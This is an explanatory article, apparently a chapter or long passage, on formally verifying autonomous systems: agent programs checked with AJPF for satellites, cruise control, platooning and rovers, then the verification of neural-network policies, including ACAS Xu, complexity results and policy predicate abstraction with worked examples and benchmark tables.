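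Fisher and colleagues checked a property closer to what is needed: if the car believes at some point that it is safe, then from any later moment it eventually believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. The property needs the first condition because only losing the belief "safe" triggers the braking plan. "Eventually" is still too weak, because it sets no time limit and the physical proof allows only ε seconds.

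That reaction time must cover everything between a change on the road and the car's response. Raising ε from 0.5 to 1 second in the example increases the required gap from about 58 to 84 metres. In *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, Loos, Witmer and colleagues studied the same trade-off for cars that receive updates by radio. Waiting longer makes an update more likely to arrive, but lowers the maximum safe acceleration.

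### Checking assumptions on the road

Engineers can also monitor an assumption while the machine runs. In an experiment that Louise Dennis describes, researchers assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. These assumptions reduced the check of the braking property from 4,906 states to 1,677, and from about 32 minutes to 8. The researchers used the same formal description to restrict the model checker's inputs and to generate a monitor that detects violations of the assumptions.

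The monitor was tested on a version of the program that could no longer override a driver who accelerates when it isn't safe. This version still satisfied the property under the assumptions, but not in general. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor correctly reported that an assumption had been violated. The report comes only after the assumption has failed, so the designers still have to decide what the car should do next, such as hand over to a person or enter a fail-safe mode.

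### Joining a platoon

The cruise-control proof separates decisions from motion. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) also separates decisions from timing. A *platoon* is a line of vehicles in which a person drives the first one and the rest follow automatically. Each vehicle has an agent written in Gwendolen, the language also used for the satellite's agent.

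To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres, and sends its agreement once the gap exists. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane. Automatic speed control then brings the vehicle up to the one in front, and automatic steering switches on when they are less than 20 metres apart. The leader then tells the vehicle behind to close the gap to about 5 metres.

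AJPF was too slow to check the whole platoon and could not express deadlines, so Kamali and colleagues divided the work between two tools:

| | AJPF | Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata |
|---|---|---|
| What it ran | The real code of one agent, with simple stand-ins for its vehicle and messages | A hand-built model of a leader and three followers, with the agents' internal reasoning removed |
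| Example of a result | If a vehicle never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane | If a vehicle receives an agreement, the vehicle asked to make room has already done so |
| Time | About 12 hours | Less than 3 seconds |

Together, these results mean that a vehicle starts to change lane only when there is room, provided that an agent never believes the leader has agreed when it has not.

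The AJPF result rules out a vehicle changing lane first and getting permission later, though it may seem too weak to do so. The checker also explores the future in which permission never arrives, and the early lane change would violate the property there.

Kamali and colleagues prove that combining the tools' results is sound. The stand-ins used in AJPF have no clocks, so they allow every order of events that the timed versions allow, and possibly more. Removing an agent's reasoning from the Uppaal model does not affect timing, because the agents' code contains no time limits and the researchers assume it runs quickly. No requirement combines timing with an agent's reasoning, as "within 5 seconds the agent believes it has permission" would.

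The proof also depends on the hand-built model matching the agents' code. Kamali and colleagues expressed the model's untimed behaviour as formulas and checked those against the code. They planned to generate the model automatically, which would give a stronger link between the model and the code.

The published timings appear inconsistent. Engineers estimated that changing lane takes 20 ± 5 seconds, and that adjusting the spacing and catching up take 10 ± 5 seconds each. Uppaal proved that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50. But the estimates add up to 30 to 70 seconds for joining and 20 to 40 for leaving, so the model presumably uses different figures from those in the text. Until the correct figures are known, the proof does not establish how long these manoeuvres take in real vehicles.

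Kamali and colleagues left the steering and speed controllers to standard control theory. They also left out the procedures for coping with communication delays. Adding those procedures made the state space so large that AJPF could not verify any property. Delays are probably among the situations in which a platoon most needs verified decisions.

### Adding space to the proof

The 2016 analysis assumed that lane changes were safe. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added a controller to check for free space. Each vehicle has a *reservation*, the stretch of road it occupies plus the distance it needs to stop. Before changing lane, the vehicle places a *claim* on part of the next lane, like a turn signal. The controller turns the claim into a reservation only if it does not overlap with another vehicle's claim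 or reservation. Otherwise, the controller withdraws the claim and reports a failure to the agent.

The new controller and the agent exchange messages in the same orders as before, so the researchers did not repeat the 12-hour AJPF checks, which is an advantage of checking decisions separately. However, the paper mentions "only minor changes" to the agent program, and strictly speaking, even a minor change calls for a new check. The researchers used Uppaal again, on a leader and four vehicles, to show that the system never gets stuck, that vehicles can still join and leave, and that the time limits still hold.

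For collision safety, Kamali and colleagues reused a theorem already proved in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Under this theorem, no two reservations ever overlap if every vehicle keeps its distance from those in front and behind, and no vehicle turns a claim into a reservation while there is a potential collision. They proved that their controller meets the second condition, which governs lane changes. They assumed that vehicles outside the platoon meet it too, and that every vehicle keeps its distance.

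Real platoons seem to break the assumption about distance. A vehicle's reservation includes its whole stopping distance, which is 90 m if it brakes at 5 m/s² from 30 m/s. With vehicles 5 m apart, the reservations would overlap at any speed above about 7 m/s (25 km/h). So the theorem appears not to cover close following at motorway speeds, which is the main reason to form a platoon.

### Contracts for a rover

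In these examples, the researchers worked out a separate way to combine the results for each system. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes writing a contract for every module in first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there exists". The contract then guides whichever verification method suits the module, including testing.

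Louise Dennis applies this to a rover that searches a disaster area for sources of heat. Each contract lists the module's inputs, the variables it may change, its assumption and its guarantee. Two rules combine the contracts:

- If a module receives an input while its assumption holds, it eventually produces an output, and its guarantee then holds. Facts about variables that it may not change remain true.
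- If one module's output feeds another module, the other module receives it.

Different modules call for different tools:

| Part of the rover | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that chooses where to go | AJPF | If it believes it needs to recharge, it chooses the charger; otherwise it chooses the hottest position |
| Route planner | Event-B, a proof-based modelling method | Every route it suggests includes the current target |
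| Whole rover | Deduction from the contracts | If every suggested route is too long for the battery, the rover eventually has a route to the charger, or no such route exists |

The deduction does not strictly follow from the module results, because AJPF checked the choosing agent only for particular positions built into its stand-in world, whereas the contract covers all positions. Louise Dennis acknowledges this gap. The printed formula for the whole rover also ends with the condition that the set of routes is *not* empty, which is the opposite of the condition in the accompanying sentence. The planner could satisfy the printed condition by finding a route to anywhere.

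The rule about unchanged variables works if modules take turns, but it can fail if they run at the same time. For example, a battery can drain while the route planner is working, so a statement about its charge may be true when planning starts and false when it ends, even though the planner never changed the charge.

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework in which modules exchange messages. Its main example is a rover that inspects a nuclear store. The group has also applied a mixture of methods to a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity. Their tool VANDA automatically turns contracts into monitors for the running robot.

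Engineers choose a suitable method for each module and judge whether its result is good enough, without proving that the result implies the module's contract. The monitors serve as a safety net. This makes the approach practical for modules that nobody can verify formally, but the final deduction is only as reliable as the engineers' judgements. Cardoso and colleagues discuss attaching a level of confidence to each module's verification, which would at least make the weak points visible.

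Mixing methods can also mean verifying a less accurate model. Luckcuck and colleagues describe earlier work on an inspection rover in which a contract-based model checker could not verify the planner's requirements on grids larger than 4 by 4. An Event-B proof covered grids of any size, but it used a simplified model of the planner.

### Is a guarantee about beliefs enough?

Dennis and colleagues claim only that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. An obvious objection is that passengers care about collisions, and a car can still crash when its software believes it is safe. Dennis and colleagues reply that nobody can guarantee what will happen in the real world, and that it is better to state assumptions next to the theorem than to hide them in a model.

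Every guarantee about the physical world is conditional, as they say, but it is worth little if its conditions rarely hold, and conditions that contain "always" are hard to meet. Suppose each reading of the rescue robot's sensor is correct with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all readings are correct is about 83% for nine readings and about 13% for 100. The robot may succeed more often than that, since not every error matters, but a theorem that assumes perfect sensors can't be used to show this.

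Dennis and colleagues recognise this problem and would like to prove probabilistic statements, for example that if the sensors and the actions are each 98% reliable, the agent has a 97% chance of never believing that something bad has happened. Even that conclusion is about a belief, so turning it into a probability of collision would require knowing how often the car believes it is safe when it isn't. This is especially hard to establish when a neural network interprets the camera images.

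## What changes when the decisions are learned?

A neural network can choose the actions as well as interpret the camera images. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that training then produces the logic a programmer would otherwise have written. Checking the decision layer separately relied on a finite set of interface predicates, readable beliefs and goals, a finite number of control states, and edits that stay local, and training affects each of these differently.

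The satellite's decision layer took 25 true-or-false predicates as input. A neural network usually receives the raw numbers, so there is no finite list of inputs to try. A designer can add a component that converts the numbers into predicates and train the network on those alone, but the network then can't use any extra information in the exact values.

Even tiny networks can lack readable beliefs. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first has weights of 0, 1 and −1 and computes exactly max(x₁, x₂). The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, which make its purpose harder to see. Its output is 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it looks like an approximate maximum. Working through the weights shows that, for positive inputs, the output stays within 1% of the larger input, give or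 take 0.07, as long as the second input is more than about 9% of the first. Below that, one unit switches off and the output for (100, 0) is 107.9, which someone who tried a few ordinary inputs would probably miss.

Control states can become simpler. An agent program accumulates beliefs and goals, which is why AJPF had to explore 117,554 states of the satellite program. A feed-forward network has no memory, so it always responds to the same input in the same way. A recurrent network, however, keeps its memory in a hidden state, a list of real numbers that can take infinitely many values.

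When the decisions are learned, changing one behaviour can invalidate proofs about the others. Kamali and colleagues could add a lane-change controller to their platoon without repeating their AJPF checks. But retraining a network usually changes every weight, so proofs about the old network no longer apply.

### What replaces a belief

AJPF proved that the cruise-control agent accelerates only if it believes "safe". A network has no list of beliefs to look up, so the property has to refer to the state itself. The network must pick an action only in states where the action's precondition holds:

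for every state s: if π(s) = accelerate, then safe(s)

Here π is the policy and safe(s) is the distance condition, calculated from the positions and speeds in s. One advantage over the belief version is that the condition is part of the property, so there is no separate code for "safe" to verify. The formula still has to be right, and the sensors still have to report s correctly.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can go forward, left or right, and must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. This property consists of a set X of inputs, here all sensor readings close to one nominal reading, and a set Y of forbidden outputs, here those where "forward" has the highest score. A verifier searches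 for an input in X whose output is in Y.

This covers only obstacles that produce readings close to the nominal one. Proving that the robot never drives at any obstacle would require a set X containing every reading that an obstacle ahead could cause. Defining that set may be feasible for a handful of distance measurements, but nobody knows how to do it for camera images. Like a belief property, this property can also hold trivially, for example if the robot never moves forward.

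### Four kinds of learned planner

How much of the old method survives depends on what goes into the planner and what comes out.

| Planner | Input | Output | What is left of the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network over symbolic state | Predicates or whole numbers | One of a few actions | Both sides |
| Network that picks a manoeuvre | Continuous quantities such as distance and speed | One of a few actions | The output side |
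| End-to-end network | Camera and other sensor data | A path to follow | Neither side |
| Language model | Text | A plan, as text | The plan, if it uses a fixed set of actions |

Learned decisions are easiest to check when the network takes symbolic state as input. The satellite's 25 predicates have about 34 million combinations of truth values. Running a network with 13,000 weights on all of them takes about 4 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which a graphics card can do in seconds. This produces a complete table of decisions that an ordinary model checker can use. If the state includes integer variables with large ranges, the table becomes too big, and methods such as policy predicate abstraction group the states instead.

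ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the standard example of using networks to pick a manoeuvre. Its designers computed a huge lookup table, then trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network takes the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. The previous recommendation helps determine which network runs next, so ACAS Xu keeps a small, readable control state outside its networks.

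In an end-to-end network, neither the precondition nor the decision is easy to state. A property such as "do not enter a closed lane" needs a definition of a closed lane in terms of pixels. Bollig similarly argues that if somebody could write down the definition of a dog, there would probably be no need for a network to recognise one.

A language model is at least as hard to analyse, but its output can be easier. If it writes plans using a fixed set of actions, a model checker can examine each plan before a robot carries it out. Any guarantee applies only to the plan that was checked, not to the language model that wrote it.

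### When every decision passes and the car still crashes

All the properties so far are *step-wise checks*, which cover a single decision but not its consequences. A *closed-loop* check covers how the planner and its environment affect each other over many steps.

The toy network from the first section accelerates exactly when g − 2c is greater than 1, where g is the gap in tens of metres and c is the closing speed in metres per second. Suppose the requirement is to accelerate only if the gap exceeds 10 metres plus 20 metres for every metre per second of closing speed, and to brake otherwise. This is the same rule in different units, so the network satisfies the requirement in every possible state.

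Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 15 metres apart. The closing speed is zero, so the network is allowed to accelerate. The leader then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The follower starts braking almost at once, but can brake at only 5. It needs 90 metres to stop, but the leader stops 71 metres ahead of where the follower began. They collide after about three seconds, even though every decision met the requirement.

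The obvious reply is that the requirement was wrong, because it ignored the cars' own speeds and brakes. That is true, but finding the right requirement means analysing the motion. Suppose an analyst finds a set I of states, and a set of allowed actions for each state, such that:

1. In every state in I, the network picks an allowed action.
2. From every state in I, every allowed action keeps the system in I until the next decision.

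If both conditions hold, a system that starts in I always stays there. The first condition requires checking the network one step at a time, and the second requires a proof about motion that does not involve the network. The cruise-control theorem of Loos and colleagues provides that proof for a follower that may accelerate only if the distance condition holds and must otherwise brake. The theorem would also apply to a network that runs at least once per reaction time and is proved to obey this rule for every gap and every pair of speeds. Separate checking can therefore work for a learned planner, provided somebody can find a suitable I and the verifier can check the network.

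Many properties that people check do not come from such an analysis. For example, one property for ACAS Xu requires a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) instead studied the closed loop of decisions and motion. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every recommendation immediately and the intruder flies straight. In one case they found, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, about 18.5 kilometres away. The aircraft is flying too slowly to get clear, so the two pass within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

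### Why even one decision is hard to check

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by first calculating bounds on each unit's input. In the toy network, if the gap g is between 40 and 60 metres and the closing speed c is between 0 and 1, then g − 2c is always positive. The first hidden unit is therefore on and the second is off, so the verifier doesn't need to split the problem into separate cases.

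If the closing speed can be anything from 0 to 3, either unit could be on. Simple bounds put the first unit's output between 0 and 6 and the second's between 0 and 2, so the verifier has to allow outputs of 6 and 2 together, even though one of the outputs is always zero. This over-approximation can cause a spurious counterexample. The usual remedy, *branch and bound*, splits the inputs into smaller regions or the units into cases and calculates tighter bounds for each part.

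The bounds prove the property if they contain no forbidden outputs, and refute it if they contain only forbidden outputs. If they contain both forbidden and allowed outputs, the region must be split again. Under Marzari and colleagues' formal definition, there is a violation only if all the outputs within the bounds are forbidden. Taken literally, this would allow a policy to pass even if it chose a forbidden action in part of the region.

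Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. It is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables, because a network can encode the formula. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero forces each input x to be either 0 (false) or 1 (true). For the clause "a or b or not c", the expression 1 − max(0, c − a − b) is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The encoding needs only a few ReLU units per variable and one per clause, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve all such formulas quickly.

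Making the network narrow does not help. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that the problem remains NP-complete with at most four units per layer. They also asked whether a network can ever reach a given region if its output becomes its next input. A closed loop has this form if a single network represents both the decisions and the motion. The difficulty depends on the time limit:

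| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Written as a row of marks, one per step | NP-complete |
| Written as an ordinary number, so that a few digits allow millions of steps | NEXP-complete, which means exponential time in the worst case |
| None | Undecidable |

These are worst cases, from networks built to imitate a computer. Trained networks can be much easier to verify, and size alone is a poor guide to how hard verification will be. The benchmarks in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues' *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* range from ACAS Xu, with 13,000 parameters and 5 inputs, to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some questions about the classifier let only one pixel vary, which leaves far less to search than the parameter count suggests.

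AJPF ran the agent's actual code, but many network verifiers analyze the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds its calculations, and Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to a decision boundary can appear or vanish depending on how the software does the arithmetic.

### Memory and attention

If a planner has memory, each decision depends on everything it has seen so far. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether some sequence of inputs makes its output reach a given threshold. In practice, as Marzari and colleagues emphasise, verification also requires knowing which hidden states can occur. If the verifier allows every value within some range, it will include states that no sequence of inputs could produce, and report failures that cannot happen.

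Transformers, the networks behind language models, instead use *attention*, which calculates how much weight each part of the input should have for each other part and multiplies by those weights. These multiplications, and the exponentials commonly used to set the weights, cannot be divided into a finite number of linear cases, so splitting on units no longer gives an exact answer.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any input makes a transformer give a particular answer. This is undecidable for a theoretical class of transformers with inputs of any length. It becomes decidable if the input length is limited or the arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, as it does on real computers, but deciding it can still take exponential time. The transformers in the 2026 competition are correspondingly small, with two or three layers, and the questions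 allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

### How far the tools get

Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover one step or many, and how strong their guarantees are. They also rate how easily each method applies to trained policies. Only three entries in their main table cover many steps, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees.

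Their survey includes a benchmark, taken from an earlier paper by the same group, for finding all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. This is harder than finding one, but more useful to someone who wants to retrain the policy. For VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the results were:

| Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
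| PREMAP, an approximation | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

PREMAP was about 500 times faster than exact enumeration. Its results are enough to show where the policy needs work, but it missed 9.2% of the unsafe region, so an input outside the reported region could still be unsafe. The survey gives exact results only for VCAS. On a task where one aircraft rejoins another in formation, PREMAP took 11 minutes to find 79%.

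Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, so they had no comparable results to report. They attribute this to the difficulty of modelling the motion, the uncertainty and the requirements over time. The 2026 competition includes some control problems, such as the stability of a simulated quadrotor, but converts them into questions about a network's inputs and outputs.

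The hand-written systems relied on contracts between components. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that nobody has yet applied such contracts to learned policies at the scale that practical robots need. They add that many verification tools accept only fairly small feed-forward networks, whereas the best robot policies increasingly use diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, and transformers.

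The safety case for driverless cars already on the road relies on statistics instead. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in the United States, says its technology does better than statistically comparable human drivers and greatly reduces injury crashes (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). But a crash rate averages over every situation, so it can be low even if the cars keep repeating a specific mistake. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo was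 still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, according to Claims Journal. Regulators are also investigating why its cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after a software update meant to prevent it.

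## Can a neural policy over discrete states be proved safe?

The closest learned counterpart to the satellite's rule-based agent is a network that takes a few whole numbers as input and picks one of a few actions. For example, in Blocksworld, a standard problem in planning research, the state records where each block is, the actions move blocks between stacks, and a state might count as unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. There is no continuous motion to analyse, so verification only has to determine whether the network's choices can ever lead to an unsafe state.

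There are usually too many states to determine whether a policy is safe by running its network on every one. Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, give lower bounds of 10⁸ states for a problem with four blocks, 10¹⁰ for one with six blocks and 10¹⁴ for a delivery problem called Transport. Marcel Vinzent, Jörg Hoffmann and others, mostly at Saarland University in Germany, have therefore developed *policy predicate abstraction*, a method for proving properties of large groups of states at once.

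### Asking about groups of states

The method needs a hand-written model of the world in which each variable is a whole number within fixed bounds. Each action has a condition for when it is possible and a rule for how it changes the variables. An action can have several outcomes, such as a move that either succeeds or fails. The user specifies which states the system can start in and which are unsafe.

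The verifier groups states by predicates, which here are linear conditions such as "x is at least 4" or "x is at most y". States that satisfy exactly the same predicates form one *abstract state*. The satellite's agent received only its interface predicates, but here the predicates are used only in the proof, and the network still receives the exact numbers.

To work out how the policy moves between groups of states, the verifier repeatedly checks whether one group contains a state in which the network picks a given action and the result lies in another group. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that there are none. If such a state exists, the verifier draws an arrow from the first group to the second. It then follows the arrows from every group that contains a start state. If they never lead to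 a group that contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

This is an over-approximation because a single state in a group is enough to create an arrow. The arrows into and out of a group may depend on different states, in which case no real execution follows both.

### A policy that stops just in time

Take a counter x that runs from 0 to 5 and starts at 0, where 5 is unsafe. The action "advance" adds 1 and "wait" does nothing. A small network scores the two actions as follows:

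advance: max(0, 3 − x) + 3·max(0, x − 3)

wait: max(0, x − 2)

| x | Advance | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | advance |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | advance |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | advance |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | wait |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | advance |

The counter rises to 3 and stays there, so the policy is safe. If the counter were at 4, the network would advance into the unsafe state. A step-wise check of the property "never advance at 4" would therefore reject the network, even though the counter never reaches 4.

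The verifier begins with one predicate, "x is at least 5", which separates states 0 to 4 from state 5. It then checks whether the network ever advances from one of the states 0 to 4 to state 5. The network does so from state 4, so the verifier draws an arrow from the group containing the start state to the unsafe group.

Next, the verifier checks whether this path is real. The only start state is 0, and advancing from 0 leads to 1, so the path is spurious. To rule it out, the verifier computes the *weakest precondition*, which is what must be true before an advance for x to be at least 5 afterwards. Here that is x + 1 ≥ 5, or x ≥ 4. The verifier adds "x is at least 4" as a second predicate, which gives three groups: 0 to 3, 4 alone and 5 alone.

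Can the policy now get from the first group to 4? The solver looks for an x that satisfies all of these:

0 ≤ x ≤ 3

x + 1 = 4

max(0, 3 − x) + 3·max(0, x − 3) > max(0, x − 2)

The second line forces x to be 3, which turns the third into 0 > 1. There is no solution, so no action leads from the first group straight to 5. The policy therefore stays between 0 and 3 forever, which completes the proof after one refinement.

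The proof depends on the network, since a counter that always advanced would reach the unsafe value, 5, after five steps. But the proof doesn't require computing what the network does at 0, 1 or 2. If the unsafe value were a million and the network's thresholds were shifted to match, one refinement would still be enough, while running the policy step by step would mean visiting 999,999 states.

### One network per question

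The obvious alternative is bounded model checking, which uses a single, larger solver query to check whether any sequence of, say, ten steps leads from a start state to an unsafe one. The network receives a different state at each step, so the query must contain ten copies of the network. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 128 ReLU units, and ten copies have 1,280, so the solver may have to consider up to 2¹²⁸⁰ on/off patterns instead of 2¹²⁸. Policy predicate abstraction needs many more queries, but each contains only one copy of the network.

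Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) compared the two in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. One of their tasks was the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3-by-3 frame and certain tile positions are unsafe. With a limit of 12 hours, their bounded model checker covered paths of up to 7 steps for one policy with 16 units per layer, 3 steps with 32 units, and none with 64. On Blocksworld it covered 4 to 6 steps. Even when this kind of check finds nothing wrong, it doesn't show that longer runs are safe.

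Checking one network copy at a time still takes a lot of computation. A general-purpose SMT solver rarely finished, so Vinzent and colleagues turned to Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks. Marabou works with real numbers instead of whole ones. If it finds no solution, there is no whole-number solution either. If it finds a fractional solution, the verifier splits the problem in two. For example, when checking whether the toy network ever advances for x between 3 and 4, Marabou might return 3.7, which is not a possible state. The verifier would then check x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 4 separately.

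### Too few predicates, or too many

In 2022 people still had to supply the predicates by hand, and the running time depended heavily on how many they chose. With few predicates, each group is large, so the solver has to reason about the network over a wide range of inputs, but the number of groups grows rapidly as predicates are added. The best results came from intermediate numbers of predicates. On two Blocksworld tasks, the running time was shortest with 40% and 56% of the full set, where the predicates captured everything about the blocks and ignored the variables that record the cost of moves.

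At that point the verifier proved the Blocksworld policies safe from every start state. On the 8-puzzle it did so for 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states. It did worst on Racetrack, where a car must avoid the walls of a track. There it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, which removes the benefit of grouping them.

More surprisingly, when the experiments used enough predicates, verifying the system together with its network was sometimes faster than running ordinary predicate abstraction on the system alone. Each question about a network is harder to answer, but a fixed policy visits far fewer states than a system that may take any action. Vinzent and colleagues point out that this speedup depends on the networks being small.

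### Learning from false alarms

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated the choice of predicates using *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. This method builds a coarse abstraction, finds a path to an unsafe group of states, and checks whether the path is real. If it is not, the method adds predicates and repeats the process.

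In that example, the false alarm came from the transitions, because advancing once from 0 cannot lead to 5, regardless of the network. With a learned policy, a path can also be spurious because of the actions the network selects. Suppose the counter has a third action, "jump", that goes straight to 5 from anywhere, and a different network selects "jump" at 4 but otherwise selects the same actions as before.

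The verifier starts with "x is at least 5" again and finds that the network can jump from the group 0 to 4 into the unsafe state. This time the counter could follow the path, since jumping from 0 does lead to 5, but the network advances at 0. The solver's *witness*, a state where the network does jump, is 4. *Witness splitting* adds a predicate that separates 0 from 4, in this case "x is less than 4", so the groups are once more 0 to 3, 4 and 5. The network never jumps from the first group and never advances from 3, so the policy is safe.

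When the states have several variables, witness splitting adds a predicate for each variable whose value differs between the two states. The verifier also computes the weakest preconditions of these predicates for the earlier steps, so that the distinction is preserved back to the start of the path.

A cruder method separates the state where the network disagreed from every other state. In the jump example, it would first single out 0, then find the same problem at 1, 2 and 3. It would need four refinements instead of one. On the benchmarks, it was faster for 11 mostly easier policies, but witness splitting solved three more policies.

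To save computation, the verifier checks a suspicious path by choosing one real sequence of states and running the network on each state. If the network deviates from the path, another sequence with the same actions might still be a genuine violation. Checking for one would require a single query with a copy of the network for each step, which the method is designed to avoid. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still eventually proves the policy safe or finds a real violation, because each refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group and there are finitely many states. In the worst case, it ends with one group for every state, so the theorem gives no guarantee about how long this takes.

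Witness splitting doesn't account for why the network behaved differently. If the state included the weather, the method could add a predicate about it even if the weather had no effect on the network's decisions. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, tried to fix this by using a solver to identify which variables affect the decision. This sometimes helped, but no version was consistently better.

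### What the proofs cost

The 2023 experiments covered 27 policies, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, moves can fail, and some of the policies take the cost of moves into account while others ignore it. In Transport, a truck must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load. The time limit was 12 hours and the memory limit 4 GB. With witness splitting, the results were:

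| Task | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Unresolved | Time per safety proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 0 | 0 | 8.6 s to 7 h |
| 6 blocks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 min to 1.6 h |
| 8 blocks | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8.1 h |
| 8-puzzle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11.1 h and 11.7 h |
| Transport | 0 | 3 | 0 | – |

Verification time grows with both the size of the problem and the size of the network. With the smallest network that ignores costs, verification took 8.6 seconds for four blocks, 4 minutes for six and 8 hours for eight. For four blocks and policies that consider costs, it took 6 minutes with 16 units per layer, 10 minutes with 32 and 7 hours with 64. Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, with exceptions. The two 8-puzzle proofs needed 123 and 128.

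Part of this performance comes from a simple search heuristic. The verifier first explores the abstract states that disagree with the unsafe condition on the fewest predicates, so it finds suspicious paths sooner. Without the heuristic, it solved seven fewer policies.

For comparison, the researchers encoded the same networks as constraints for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and tried six of its algorithms. Five of these can in principle prove safety, but none did so for any policy. nuXmv did better at finding violations. It outperformed the new tool by a factor of 10 or more on three of the six unsafe policies and did worse on the other three. All six violations were at most four steps long, which suits a bounded search.

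The tasks are toy problems and the networks are tiny by current standards, but the proofs cover complete runs of any length, with a network making every decision. They are much closer to AJPF's proofs about the satellite's agent than a step-wise check is.

### Safe because it is stuck

A network can pick an impossible action, such as lifting a block that has another on top of it. The run then stops in the model. Because a stopped policy can't do anything unsafe, it may pass the check just by getting stuck.

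The usual remedy is *applicability filtering*, in which the system takes the highest-scoring action among those that are possible. This makes training easier but verification harder. To decide whether the network picks a given action, the solver must now check that every other action either has a lower score or is impossible, and each of these either-or conditions creates extra cases.

Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, added filtering to their tool. With filtering in its plain form, the tool solved only 7 of the same 27 policies, compared with 19 without filtering in the same experiment. They then rewrote the conditions more compactly and dropped cases that the rest of the question already decides, which raised the total with filtering to 18. For one four-block policy, the time fell from over 11 hours to 40 seconds.

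With filtering, all six 8-puzzle policies were unsafe, including the two that the 2023 experiments had proved safe. Those two proofs were the slowest, and they are still valid because they concerned the unfiltered networks. But any violation that appears only with filtering must pass through a state where the unfiltered network chose an impossible action, because otherwise the unfiltered policy could have followed the same path. So the two policies were safe without filtering at least partly because they got stuck. Similarly, a belief property can hold simply because the agent never forms the belief.

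Filtering doesn't fully solve this problem, because the toy policy always picks a possible action but still waits at 3 forever. Vinzent and Hoffmann leave proving that a policy eventually reaches its goal to future work. AJPF could prove such liveness properties for agent programs, but Marzari and colleagues warn that combining the model of a learned policy with an automaton for the property can make the model exponentially larger.

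### How likely is failure?

A safety check that ignores how likely each outcome is will often be too strict. If a gripper drops a block once in a thousand moves, almost any policy can eventually reach an unsafe state, so it is more useful to ask how likely that is.

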